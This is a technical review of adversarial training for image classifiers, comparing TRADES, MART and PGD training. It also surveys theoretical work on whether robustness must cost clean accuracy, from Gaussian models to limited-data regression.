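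| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 95.34 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on changes caused by random noise | 94.64 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary loss plus loss on PGD examples | 85.25 | 45.89 |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 |

At β = 6, TRADES was 9.6 points more robust than PGD training and 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. At β = 1 it was slightly better on both, so TRADES improved on the trade-off that PGD training had reached. Its clean accuracy was still well below the 95.29% of a standard network of the same design, by 6.7 points at β = 1 and 10.4 points at β = 6.

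The other penalties help show which parts of TRADES matter. Penalising changes in the prediction caused by random noise gave almost no robustness, so the search for the worst alteration is essential. Adding the loss on PGD examples to the ordinary loss includes such a search, but it compares the prediction on the altered input with the label rather than with the prediction on the original input. This gave 10.7 points less robust accuracy than TRADES at β = 6, with nearly the same clean accuracy. That difference is the best evidence in the 2019 paper for comparing the two predictions, although it may also depend on the relative weight of the two losses.

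TRADES was also the basis of the winning entry in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. Entrants defended classifiers for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The classifiers returned only their predicted label, so attackers had no gradients or confidence scores. The organisers attacked each classifier with the five best entries from the contest's attack track and measured the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change that caused a mistake. The TRADES entry's average was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. This result is evidence that the method is robust on a harder dataset, but the score doesn't measure how much clean accuracy the method loses.

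### Results under AutoAttack

Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 53.08% robust accuracy for TRADES at β = 6 and 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Both figures are at least three points lower than under 20-step PGD, but TRADES still leads by nine points. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, TRADES had about 92.8% robust accuracy and Mądry's network had 88.5%, although the two networks had different architectures.

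More attack steps would have revealed little of the overestimate. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 only from 56.61% to 56.43%. One part of AutoAttack, a version of PGD that uses a different loss and targets each wrong class in turn, lowered it to 53.10%. Some of the other attacks in the 2019 paper were far too weak to be informative. Under L-BFGS, an early optimisation method, the same network still had 81.58% accuracy.

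Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks that use another network's gradients. Against images altered to fool a standard CIFAR-10 network, TRADES at β = 1 had 87.60% accuracy and a PGD-trained network had 84.39%. This 3.2-point gap matches the gap in their clean accuracies, so the test gives little evidence that TRADES is more robust. In a harder test, the researchers attacked each of these two networks with images made against the other, and accuracy was 70.14% for TRADES and 66.00% for PGD training.

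### MART and misclassified images

TRADES applies the same β to every image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested whether misclassified images need different treatment. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD and collected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without an attack, and an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, changing how it learned from one of the two sets.

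Leaving the misclassified images unaltered during retraining sharply reduced robustness, while leaving the correctly classified ones unaltered reduced it only slightly. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference. Applying a KL penalty like the one in TRADES to either group improved robustness, but applying it to the misclassified images helped more.

Their method, MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), therefore weights the penalty by how little probability the network gives the correct class on the unaltered image:

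$$\text{BCE}(\tilde p, y) + \lambda\, D(p\|\tilde p)\,(1 - p_y)$$

In MART, λ multiplies the penalty, so it has the role of β in TRADES. The first term, a boosted cross-entropy, is

$$\text{BCE}(\tilde p, y) = -\log \tilde p_y - \log\big(1 - \max_{k\ne y}\tilde p_k\big)$$

The second part of MART's boosted cross-entropy loss grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. MART searches for alterations that raise the ordinary cross-entropy, as PGD training does, and has no separate loss on unaltered images.

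The factor 1 − p_y is 0.2 for image A above and 0.8 for image B, so MART reduces the penalty on A much more than on B. The boosted cross-entropy is 1.83 for A and 4.61 for B. Unlike TRADES, MART therefore concentrates on B, which the network already gets wrong.

On the wide CIFAR-10 network, MART had 84.17% clean accuracy and 58.56% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 84.22% and 56.40% for TRADES. On a ResNet-18, MART's robust accuracy was 5.3 points higher, again at about the same clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients with an attack that uses no gradients, but they did not run AutoAttack. With 500,000 additional unlabelled images, MART's robust accuracy was 1.9 points higher than that of a method that uses the TRADES loss, but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower, so in that setting at least, it mostly traded clean accuracy for robustness.

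### Training runs that only appear robust

Li and colleagues found that TRADES can produce networks that resist PGD but not other attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 repeatedly on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed. These are the results of two runs:

| Run | Clean accuracy (%) | Under 10-step PGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63 | 24.41 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 10.42 |

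When tested only with PGD, the unstable network appears both more accurate and more robust than the normal one, as if it had partly escaped the trade-off. Under AutoAttack, it is only half as robust as the normal one. AutoAttack's random search alone, which uses no gradients, reduced the unstable network's accuracy to 12.15%. When such an attack beats PGD by this much, the network's gradients are probably misleading.

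The researchers counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under the random search. Small values of β were the most dangerous:

| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 runs | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

These runs used batches of 256 images. With β = 3 on CIFAR-100, all ten runs failed with batches of 128 and none failed with batches of 512. Most of the experiments kept the learning rate constant, which makes failures more likely than lowering it during training, as most recipes do. When the researchers lowered it, none of the three runs at β = 3 failed. All three runs at β = 1 still failed, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

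The failures resemble label leaking in FGSM training. In one run that Li and colleagues followed closely, training accuracy on altered images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones. At the same time, the gradient of the KL penalty spiked while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed steady. They concluded that the network had overfitted to the TRADES search and reached a state in which gradient-based attacks make little progress. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

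Their remedy uses a linear approximation at the point where the attack stopped to monitor how much further the loss could rise within the budget. A large value means the attack has not converged. When the value passes a threshold, the method adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which tends to move the network out of the bad region. For seeds that had failed, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs. Clean accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.9%.

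The instability gives reason for caution about the 2019 sweep, which used batches of 128 and tested only with PGD. AutoAttack has confirmed the wide network's robustness at β = 6, but the robust accuracies at the low end of the sweep could be too high. If the 26.53% at β = 0.1 is an overestimate, the first increases in β improved robustness even more than the table shows.

### Choosing β

Zhang and colleagues recommended values of β between 1 and 10 and used 1 or 6 in their main experiments. They said the method was not very sensitive to β, but clean accuracy fell by more than five points between β = 1 and β = 5.

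A sensible choice of β depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of inputs come from an attacker and all mistakes are equally bad, overall accuracy is (1 − q) times clean accuracy plus q times robust accuracy. In the sweep, raising β from 0.1 to 1 improves overall accuracy once q exceeds about 19%, while raising it from 1 to 5 does so only above about 47%. For the wide network, going from β = 1 to 6 gained two robust points per clean point lost, so the threshold is about 33%. The trade-off varies between networks, so a value of β that suits one may not suit another.

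New methods still often start from TRADES, and some recipes that add unlabelled data use its loss. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) still listed PGD training, TRADES and MART as the standard baselines. It noted that methods without extra data typically lose more than ten points of clean accuracy.

They also compared which CIFAR-10 test images fooled each of four ResNet-18 networks, trained with PGD, TRADES, MART and a more recent method. For over 80% of the images, either all four networks resisted a ten-step PGD attack or none did. They took this as evidence that the shared training goal, giving an altered image the same label as the original, is too strict. The same agreement would also occur if some images were harder to classify robustly, whatever the loss function.

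## Does the data make the trade-off unavoidable?

TRADES and MART achieved a better trade-off than PGD training, but their networks still lost clean accuracy. If the classes overlap in a way that makes every accurate classifier fragile, no new loss function, larger network or bigger training set can recover all of that accuracy. Researchers have proved that this happens for some artificial data, but they disagree about whether it happens for photographs.

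### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed the best-known example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, and each is only weakly correlated with the label because η is small.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Each weak feature then has mean 0.03y, and its sign matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which moves the mean of the average to −0.03y. A shift of 0.06 is far too small to flip x₁ from 1 to −1.

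| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95 | 95 |

Theorem 2.1 of the paper rules out a classifier that combines the best of both rows. If ε is at least 2η and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

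For the proof, let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature does not. The clean error is pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ. Now let the attacker shift every weak feature by 2η against the label. A positive input with x₁ = +1 then has the weak features of a negative input, so it looks exactly like an unaltered negative input whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier answers "positive", which is correct for the attacked input, exactly as often as it makes a mistake on those unaltered negative inputs. Averaged over both labels, that rate is b. By the same reasoning, the classifier is right about attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature at rate a. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

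$$p\,b + (1-p)\,a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,b + p\,a\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The first inequality holds because p is at least one half. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under one particular attack, so the theorem follows. At δ = 0.05 the limit on robust accuracy is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier and involves no training set, so the limit applies to networks of any size trained on any amount of data. The proof does depend on the attack giving the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so that even a better classifier could not detect the attack.

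Tsipras and colleagues also showed that adversarial training finds the robust solution here for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. For p up to 0.975 and η of at least 4/√d (0.04 when d is 10,000), standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, both accuracies equal p. A weak feature contributes η on average towards the right answer, but the attacker can take away ε, which is larger, so any weight on the feature does more harm than good.

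The same threshold appeared in linear classifiers trained to distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels with little correlation to the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. The researchers then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. MNIST is real data, but a linear classifier can only compute a weighted sum of pixels, so the result may not carry over to deep networks.

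### Useful features that small changes destroy

The example introduced the distinction between robust and non-robust features, which many later papers use. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a useful feature as robust if it still correlates with the correct class after a small adversarial change, and as non-robust if it correlates with a different class after the change. Non-robust features usually look like noise to people.

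*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn such features from photographs. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". When they chose the targets at random, only non-robust features predicted the new labels, yet a new network trained on these images learned to classify ordinary ones. A network also learned to do this when every image of one class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently predicted the wrong class.

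The experiments are good evidence that photographs contain brittle patterns that help classify new images, but they do not show that high accuracy requires those patterns. The theorem applies only if the non-robust features contain information about the label that no robust feature supplies. This is true in the artificial data because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. In photographs, the shape of a dog may identify it just as well as any brittle pattern does.

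Later papers also limit how far the explanation applies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of network weights. Removing a bug need not reduce clean accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' mistakes to non-robust features. It also cites a 2023 argument that such features are useful only in supervised learning, where training uses labels.

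### Why separated classes allow both

The argument that the data doesn't force a trade-off starts from the distance between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They proved that for any r-separated data, there is a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy for perturbations up to r.

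The classifier measures the distance from an input to each class, meaning the distance to the nearest point that could belong to that class, and picks the closest. Take an image x of class y and an altered version x′ less than r away. Since x itself belongs to class y, the distance from x′ to class y is less than r. Every point of any other class is at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than r from x′. The classifier therefore still picks y. (At a distance of exactly r there can be a tie.)

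If the distances are divided by r and used as scores, each score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance that the input moves. Yang and colleagues call such a function locally Lipschitz and argue that robust training should aim for this kind of smoothness. A smooth function can still be accurate because its scores can change gradually across the whole gap between the classes.

They then measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (which groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as dog and fish).

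| Dataset | 2ε | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is more than three times what the proof requires, so perfect robustness on those images would be possible at budgets up to about 27/255.

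The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: two identical images with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. Identical images with different labels are zero distance apart, and no classifier can get both right. The datasets fit the definition once these images are removed, but so few images could hardly explain a loss of several percentage points in accuracy. Yang and colleagues reported no such exceptions for CIFAR-10.

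They concluded that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. They pointed out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap, and so are not r-separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the Gaussian features can take any value.

### What distances in a finite sample can show

Distinct images in a finite dataset are always some distance apart, and in high dimensions that distance tends to be large even when the underlying classes overlap. This happens in the 2018 example. If we draw 50,000 inputs from it with d = 10,000, two inputs with opposite labels differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and their ℓ∞ distance is the largest of 10,000 such differences. Even the closest pair with opposite labels will typically be more than 4 apart, over 30 times 2ε. This sample would look far better separated than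 CIFAR-10, yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this distribution can have more than 19% robust accuracy.

Measuring distances from test images to training images does not help, because new inputs from the same distribution would be just as far from the old ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They expected close pairs from different classes to be too rare to appear in the test sets, but the artificial sample contains no close pairs either.

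They also noted that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues needs ε to be at least 2η, while the usual budgets are much smaller than the measured separation. But η is how far a class shifts the average of one feature, whereas the separation, r, is how far apart individual examples are. Comparing the theorem with photographs would require measuring how much each weak pattern shifts between classes, which can't be determined from the distances between examples.

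A related gap in the proof is that its classifier needs every image that could belong to each class. It measures the distance from an image to the whole class, so an unaltered test image is always at distance zero from its own class. A learner has only the training images, and a classifier that measures distances to those is a nearest-neighbour classifier. The guarantee no longer holds for it, because a new picture of a dog may be closer to a training picture of a cat than to any training picture of a dog. Yang and colleagues pointed out that the two classifiers are the same only when the training data becomes infinite or the full classes are known.

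Human vision is a better reason to think that accurate and robust classifiers exist. People recognise most photographs correctly, and changes of 8/255 rarely affect their answers. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. A robust network might then be as accurate as people but less accurate than a standard network. So a small loss of accuracy may be unavoidable on some datasets, but this argument gives no reason to expect a loss of ten points on CIFAR-10.

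### Large gaps between training and test accuracy

Yang and colleagues then asked why training fails to find the classifiers that they believed to exist. They compared networks on training and test images, using ten-step PGD as the attack. These are the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031, in per cent:

| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Under PGD, training images | Under PGD, test images |
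|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD training | 99.8 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 43.5 |
| PGD training with dropout | 99.7 | 85.2 | 87.1 | 43.1 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 48.6 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 96.6 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 52.3 |

The PGD-trained network had both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on the training images. Its accuracy was lower on test images, by 16 points on clean images and 50 points under attack. With standard training, clean accuracy dropped by 6 points. The network was therefore large enough to fit the training images robustly, and the trade-off appeared only on new images.

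The robust networks were also much smoother. Yang and colleagues searched near each test image for the largest change in output relative to the change in input. This ratio averaged 426 for the standard network, 26 after PGD training and 13 after TRADES with β = 6. Smoother networks were usually more robust, but they still lost clean accuracy.

Dropout is a common remedy for poor generalisation. Adding it to TRADES on SVHN at β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Standard training with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy, so the drop in clean accuracy from using TRADES shrank to 2.6 points.

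The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10. Dropout made PGD training 1.7 points more accurate on clean images but slightly less robust. It narrowed the robust gap of TRADES at β = 6 from 43 to 26 points, but about 12 points of that reduction came from lower accuracy on attacked training images. The most accurate robust network with dropout reached 86.4% on clean images, still more than seven points below standard training.

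These results show that poor generalisation is an important part of the problem, but not whether the trade-off is inherent. A flexible enough network could also fit a finite sample of the 2018 example perfectly and robustly, because the sample's points are so far apart, but the limit in Theorem 2.1 would still apply on new inputs. We would therefore expect a large generalisation gap whether training missed a good classifier or no such classifier existed.

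### Robust classifiers may need to be more complex

Training can also fail because the model is too simple to express a robust classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, took human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist and looked for data on which only complex classifiers are robust.

In his first construction, each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. With n = 40,000, the sum of the features has mean 800y and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign matches y more than 99.99% of the time. (The paper gives half this mean, an error that does not affect the argument.) An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, far more than enough to reverse its sign. Random noise within the same budget mostly cancels out and barely affects accuracy.

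A small change to the classifier fixes this completely. It first rounds every feature to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then adds them up. Its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. But rounding is not a linear operation, and Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a robust error above some fixed positive level, however large n is. For linear classifiers that simply add up some chosen subset of the features, he also proved

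$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

where γ is a positive constant that does not depend on n. As the clean error of such a classifier approaches zero, its robust error approaches 100%. Using fewer features makes the classifier less vulnerable and also less accurate.

This example and that of Tsipras and colleagues both combine thousands of weak features, but they lead to opposite conclusions. Nakkiran's features take only the values +1 and −1, so a classifier can tell that a value of 0.5 has been tampered with and restore the original. The features used by Tsipras and colleagues are Gaussian and can take any value, so a shifted one looks genuine. Neither proof shows which kind of feature the brittle patterns in photographs more closely resemble, which is an empirical question.

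Nakkiran's second construction makes the trade-off much more severe. The input contains n random bits z and one extra feature equal to ε times g(z), where g is a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1. The label is g(z). A standard classifier can classify perfectly using the extra feature. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. If g is a random function, any classifier that runs in less than exponential time barely beats guessing under attack, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. Nakkiran conceded that such functions are unlikely in nature and suggested a more realistic version in which g is hard to compute only for networks of a particular size.

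*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that some data needs exponentially large ReLU networks for high robust accuracy on new inputs, even when the classes are well separated and a straight boundary divides them. Far smaller networks can fit the training data robustly. The result concerns the worst case among many distributions, so it does not establish that photographs are this hard. Still, the classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof may require a network too large to be practical. Yang and colleagues reported proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of their datasets. These networks show what is possible on those images, but not how to train one that works on new images.

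Results on MNIST fit Nakkiran's explanation. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network with TRADES at ε = 0.1. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered the smaller network's clean accuracy from 99.26% to 97.54%. The larger network's clean accuracy stayed at about 99.6%, slightly above the 99.51% from standard training. The larger network was also more robust, with 98.7% accuracy under PGD. At least on this easy dataset, most of the trade-off came from the network rather than the data.

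*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) doesn't contradict this, although it found that simpler classifiers did better under attack. There, "simple" refers to the number of classes the model must distinguish in training. On a two-class task, a model with two output classes was more robust than one that had learned finer distinctions. This result has no bearing on how complex the boundary between the two classes must be.

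### Exact trade-offs for Gaussian classes

For Gaussian data, researchers can compute the best ordinary and the best robust classifier exactly and compare them. Suppose two equally common classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A linear classifier with weights w has

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

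Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and the star marks the dual norm, as before. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) uses similar formulas to study the effect of adversarial training. Linear classifiers are enough here because the best robust classifier for such data is linear, as *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows for general covariances.

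The best ordinary weights are Σ⁻¹μ. Under an ℓ2 attack smaller than the length of μ, the best robust weights are

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves } \tau\|w\|_2 = \varepsilon$$

When the features are independent, the ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. It therefore relies heavily on features that differ little between the classes but also vary little within each class, and an attacker can easily shift those features. Adding τ to every variance reduces that reliance.

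For example, suppose the first feature has mean 2.4 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.36 and standard deviation 0.2. With ε = 0.5, τ is 0.2.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | (2.4, 9) | 99.87 | 92.6 |
| Best under attack | (2, 1.5) | 99.59 | 97.8 |

The robust classifier makes about three times as many mistakes on unaltered inputs (0.41% instead of 0.13%). Achieving the highest robust accuracy makes this loss unavoidable, although it is small here. If both features had the same variance, adding τ would rescale the two weights equally, so the two classifiers would be the same and there would be no trade-off.

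Unequal class sizes create a trade-off even when all variances are equal. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes and shows that the trade-off grows as the class sizes become more unequal. The exact results assume that the class means lie on one line and every feature has the same variance.

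The effect appears even with a single feature. Suppose the classes have means +1 and −1 and standard deviation 1, and 90% of inputs are positive. The best ordinary threshold is −1.10, because an input has to be clearly negative before the rarer label becomes the better guess. An attack with ε = 0.5 effectively moves the means to +0.5 and −0.5, so the best threshold under attack is −2.20. Using that threshold on clean inputs lowers overall accuracy from 93.0% to 91.1% and accuracy on the rare class from 46% to 12%. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) finds that, in Gaussian data, robustness lowers clean accuracy on all classes and imbalance adds a further difference between them. CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, so imbalance cannot explain the loss there.

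In linear regression, where the model predicts a number, a trade-off appears even in the simplest case. *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) summarises an exact formula for independent Gaussian inputs under an ℓ2 attack, which approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples per input dimension grows. The attacker can change a linear prediction by up to ε‖w‖₂, so smaller weights reduce the damage. When the outputs are noisy, shrinking the correct weights very slightly increases the ordinary error by much less than it reduces the damage, so the best robust weights are always too small for the best ordinary predictions. A linear classifier without an intercept avoids this conflict because multiplying all its weights by the same positive number does not change its predicted classes.

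### Linear transformers that learn from examples

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) extends the Gaussian result to models that learn a new task from examples in their input. It studies a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The model receives labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one and predicts the missing label without changing its parameters. It is trained on many Gaussian tasks that have the same μ and Σ but different random rotations. The attacker alters only the unlabelled input, within an ℓ2 limit.

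Kumano proved that adversarial training on these tasks lowers clean accuracy exactly when the attack budget is above zero and the class means differ along directions with at least two different variances (μ has nonzero components in the eigenspaces of at least two distinct eigenvalues of Σ). Clean accuracy still drops with infinitely many training tasks and labelled examples. Under the same conditions, a transformer trained the standard way does not reach the best robust accuracy.

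The theorem assumes that the attack is shorter than μ, that every direction has some variance, and that training finds the best parameters for a smooth convex loss such as the logistic loss. The transformer also needs at least as many layers as there are distinct variances of this kind. The Gaussian formulas give the drop in accuracy, which would be 0.28 percentage points in the two-feature example above.

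Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard softmax attention on two-class image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, but results varied by almost four points between runs, so this drop could be chance. The theorem does not cover these tasks. Its Gaussian classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes, and that may not be true of photographs.

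### How far robustness moves the boundary

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, also published in October, studied the question by comparing decision boundaries. They allowed every possible two-class classifier, which removes the restriction that Nakkiran had identified. They bounded the Hausdorff distance between the region that the best ordinary classifier labels positive and the region that the best robust classifier labels positive. This distance measures the largest mismatch between the regions rather than the average. Within any bounded part of the input space, it is at most a constant times √ε if the ordinary boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth.

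The result requires both class densities to be continuous and to change at a limited rate near the boundary. The data overall must have nonzero density everywhere, and the difference between the two class densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. This last condition makes one label clearly more likely even a short distance from the boundary, so moving the boundary far would cause many more errors.

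Small shifts of the boundary also have a disproportionately small effect on clean accuracy. Near the ordinary boundary both labels are almost equally likely, so relabelling a thin strip there adds few mistakes. If the strip's width is proportional to ε, the lost accuracy is roughly proportional to ε². The one-feature example with unequal classes behaves this way. At ε = 0.1 the threshold moves by 0.12 and clean accuracy falls by only about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points at ε = 0.5.

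Morris and colleagues described the 2018 theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier. The two theorems are still compatible. The strong feature in the 2018 example takes only two values, so the data has no continuous density. The 2018 theorem also applies only when ε is at least 2η, while the geometric bound is most informative for fixed data as ε shrinks towards zero.

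For photographs at the usual budgets, the geometric bound is probably too loose to be useful. In the smooth case, its constant is proportional to the number of input dimensions, d. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, d times ε is about 96, but no two images can be more than 1 apart in ℓ∞. Unless the rest of the constant is tiny, the bound doesn't restrict where the boundary can be.

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, but even the weaker √ε bound requires the number of samples to grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d). Ignoring constants, that number has more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

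## How limited training data creates a trade-off

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, a training set may have too few examples to identify it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training can then increase a model's error on unaltered inputs, even though every example it adds has the correct label. They proved this for linear regression with predictions w·x, measuring error as the average squared difference from the true value. In their setting, the outputs have no noise and the true weights give zero error with or without an attack, so the data distribution does not force a trade-off.

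### A correct example that raises the error

Suppose each input has three features and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). Its output determines the third weight but leaves the other two free. Raghunathan and colleagues assumed that training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data, a common simplification for models with more parameters than examples. Under this assumption, training sets the first two weights to 0.

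Let the true values of the first two weights be 1 and 0, and let their features be uncorrelated with variances 1 and 10. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) to the training data with its correct output, 1, forces those weights to add up to 1. The pair with the smallest norm is then (0.5, 0.5).

| Training inputs | First two weights | Error from feature 1 | Error from feature 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
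| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 × 1² = 1 | 10 × 0² = 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 × 0.5² = 0.25 | 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 | 2.75 |

The new example halves the error in the first weight. But it also introduces an error in the second weight, which had been correct by chance and whose feature varies much more. If the true third weight is 1, both inputs have the output 1, so the new input counts as a label-preserving alteration of the old one, though a very large one.

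Raghunathan and colleagues also gave a curve-fitting example in which the alterations to the inputs are small. The true function is a staircase, and most training inputs lie at the front edges of the steps. The smoothest curve through those points is a straight line, which is nearly right everywhere. Adding slightly shifted copies of the inputs forces the curve to lie flat on each step that has training inputs. Beyond the last of those steps, the curve stays flat while the staircase keeps rising, so the error grows.

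### When added data is safe

Theorem 1 gives the exact change in error. Take the part of the true weights that the original data leaves undetermined, and split it into v, which the added data determines, and w, which remains undetermined. Σ is the covariance matrix of the features (taken to have mean zero). Then

$$\text{error before} - \text{error after} = v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

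The term vᵀΣv is the benefit of learning v and is never negative, but 2wᵀΣv can be negative. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.5, −0.5), so the change is 2.75 − 4.5 = −1.75. Before the addition, v and w cancelled on the second feature. Learning v alone left nothing to offset the error in w on that feature.

Each of the following conditions is enough to make the added data safe:

- The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the length that training minimises matches the error that matters.
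- The original and added examples together determine every weight, which makes w zero.
- The addition is a single point along an eigenvector of Σ, so it does not mix directions of different variance. Adding (1, 0, 0) in the example would reduce the error to zero.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With the true weights above, adding (1, 1, 0) does harm only if the second variance is more than three times the first. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that error can increase greatly only if the true weights are much longer than those standard training finds, which means the true model must be more complex than the standard one.

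The second condition implies that the loss should vanish with enough data, but this prediction is for linear regression and may not hold for deep networks.

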